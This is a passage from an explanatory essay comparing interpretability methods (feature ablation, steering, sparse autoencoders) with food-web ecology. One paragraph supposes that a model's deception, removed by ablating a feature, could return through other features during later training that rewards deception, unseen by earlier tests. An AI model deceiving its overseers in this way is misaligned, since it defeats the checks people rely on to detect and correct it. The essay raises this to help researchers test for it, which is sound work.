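Representation engineering does not avoid interactions, however. When Ong and colleagues steered with the kind of broad directions it uses, side effects were still common. Without steering the model first, they could correctly predict whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken a behavior in 68 to 78 percent of cases. These predictions can help researchers decide what to test, but they are too unreliable to replace testing.

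Some combinations of features have a meaning that is hard to recover from their parts. *PolySAE* (2026) uses an autoencoder that can multiply features together, and one of the resulting products combines features for "coffee" and "star" in texts about Starbucks. This counts against explaining features strictly one at a time, but an explanation that includes the pair would still be made of features. The stronger claim that behavior cannot be reduced to parts would gain support if researchers had to keep adding ever larger groups of features to predict it. Pairs were nearly enough in Ma and colleagues' ablation tests, but not in their steering test.

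### How far the comparison with food webs holds

Indirect effects are calculated in almost the same way in a neural network and a food web. In qualitative food-web models, −A⁻¹*p* adds up every path from the removed species to the others. Ameisen and colleagues add up the paths between features with (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix and A contains the strengths of the connections. The main difference is that effects in a single run of a network pass only from earlier layers to later ones, so every path ends, whereas effects in a food web can loop, as they do between rats and birds.

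Experiments are far easier on a neural network than in an ecosystem, because researchers can rerun the network with any combination of ablations. They don't have to account for weather or wait for a comparison site. The main uncertainty is whether the chosen inputs represent the ones that matter.

Neural network features are less clearly defined than species. Ecologists may overlook a species, but they seldom disagree about whether an animal is a rat or a cat. The features and interactions that researchers find in a network depend on the tool they use.

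When other attention heads compensate for an ablation, they do so within the same run and with the same weights as before. This is closer to rats feeding more boldly as soon as the cats are gone than to rats breeding, since nothing in the network reproduces during a run. Researchers can therefore measure the whole response immediately, whereas an ecologist may have to wait years for populations to settle.

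Further training is more like population growth, because it adjusts the weights of the remaining parts to reduce the model's errors, and those parts can gradually take over the function of a removed part. If a developer removed a feature linked to deception and then trained the model on a task that rewarded deception, the behavior could return through other features. Ablation tests run before that training would not reveal this risk.

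Researchers can test for this adaptation in a network with a controlled comparison. They could remove the feature from one copy, leave another intact, and train both on the same data in the same order. The intact copy would show which changes training causes without the removal, like an island where cats are not removed in a field study. Testing both copies at intervals would separate the immediate effect of the removal from the slower adaptation.
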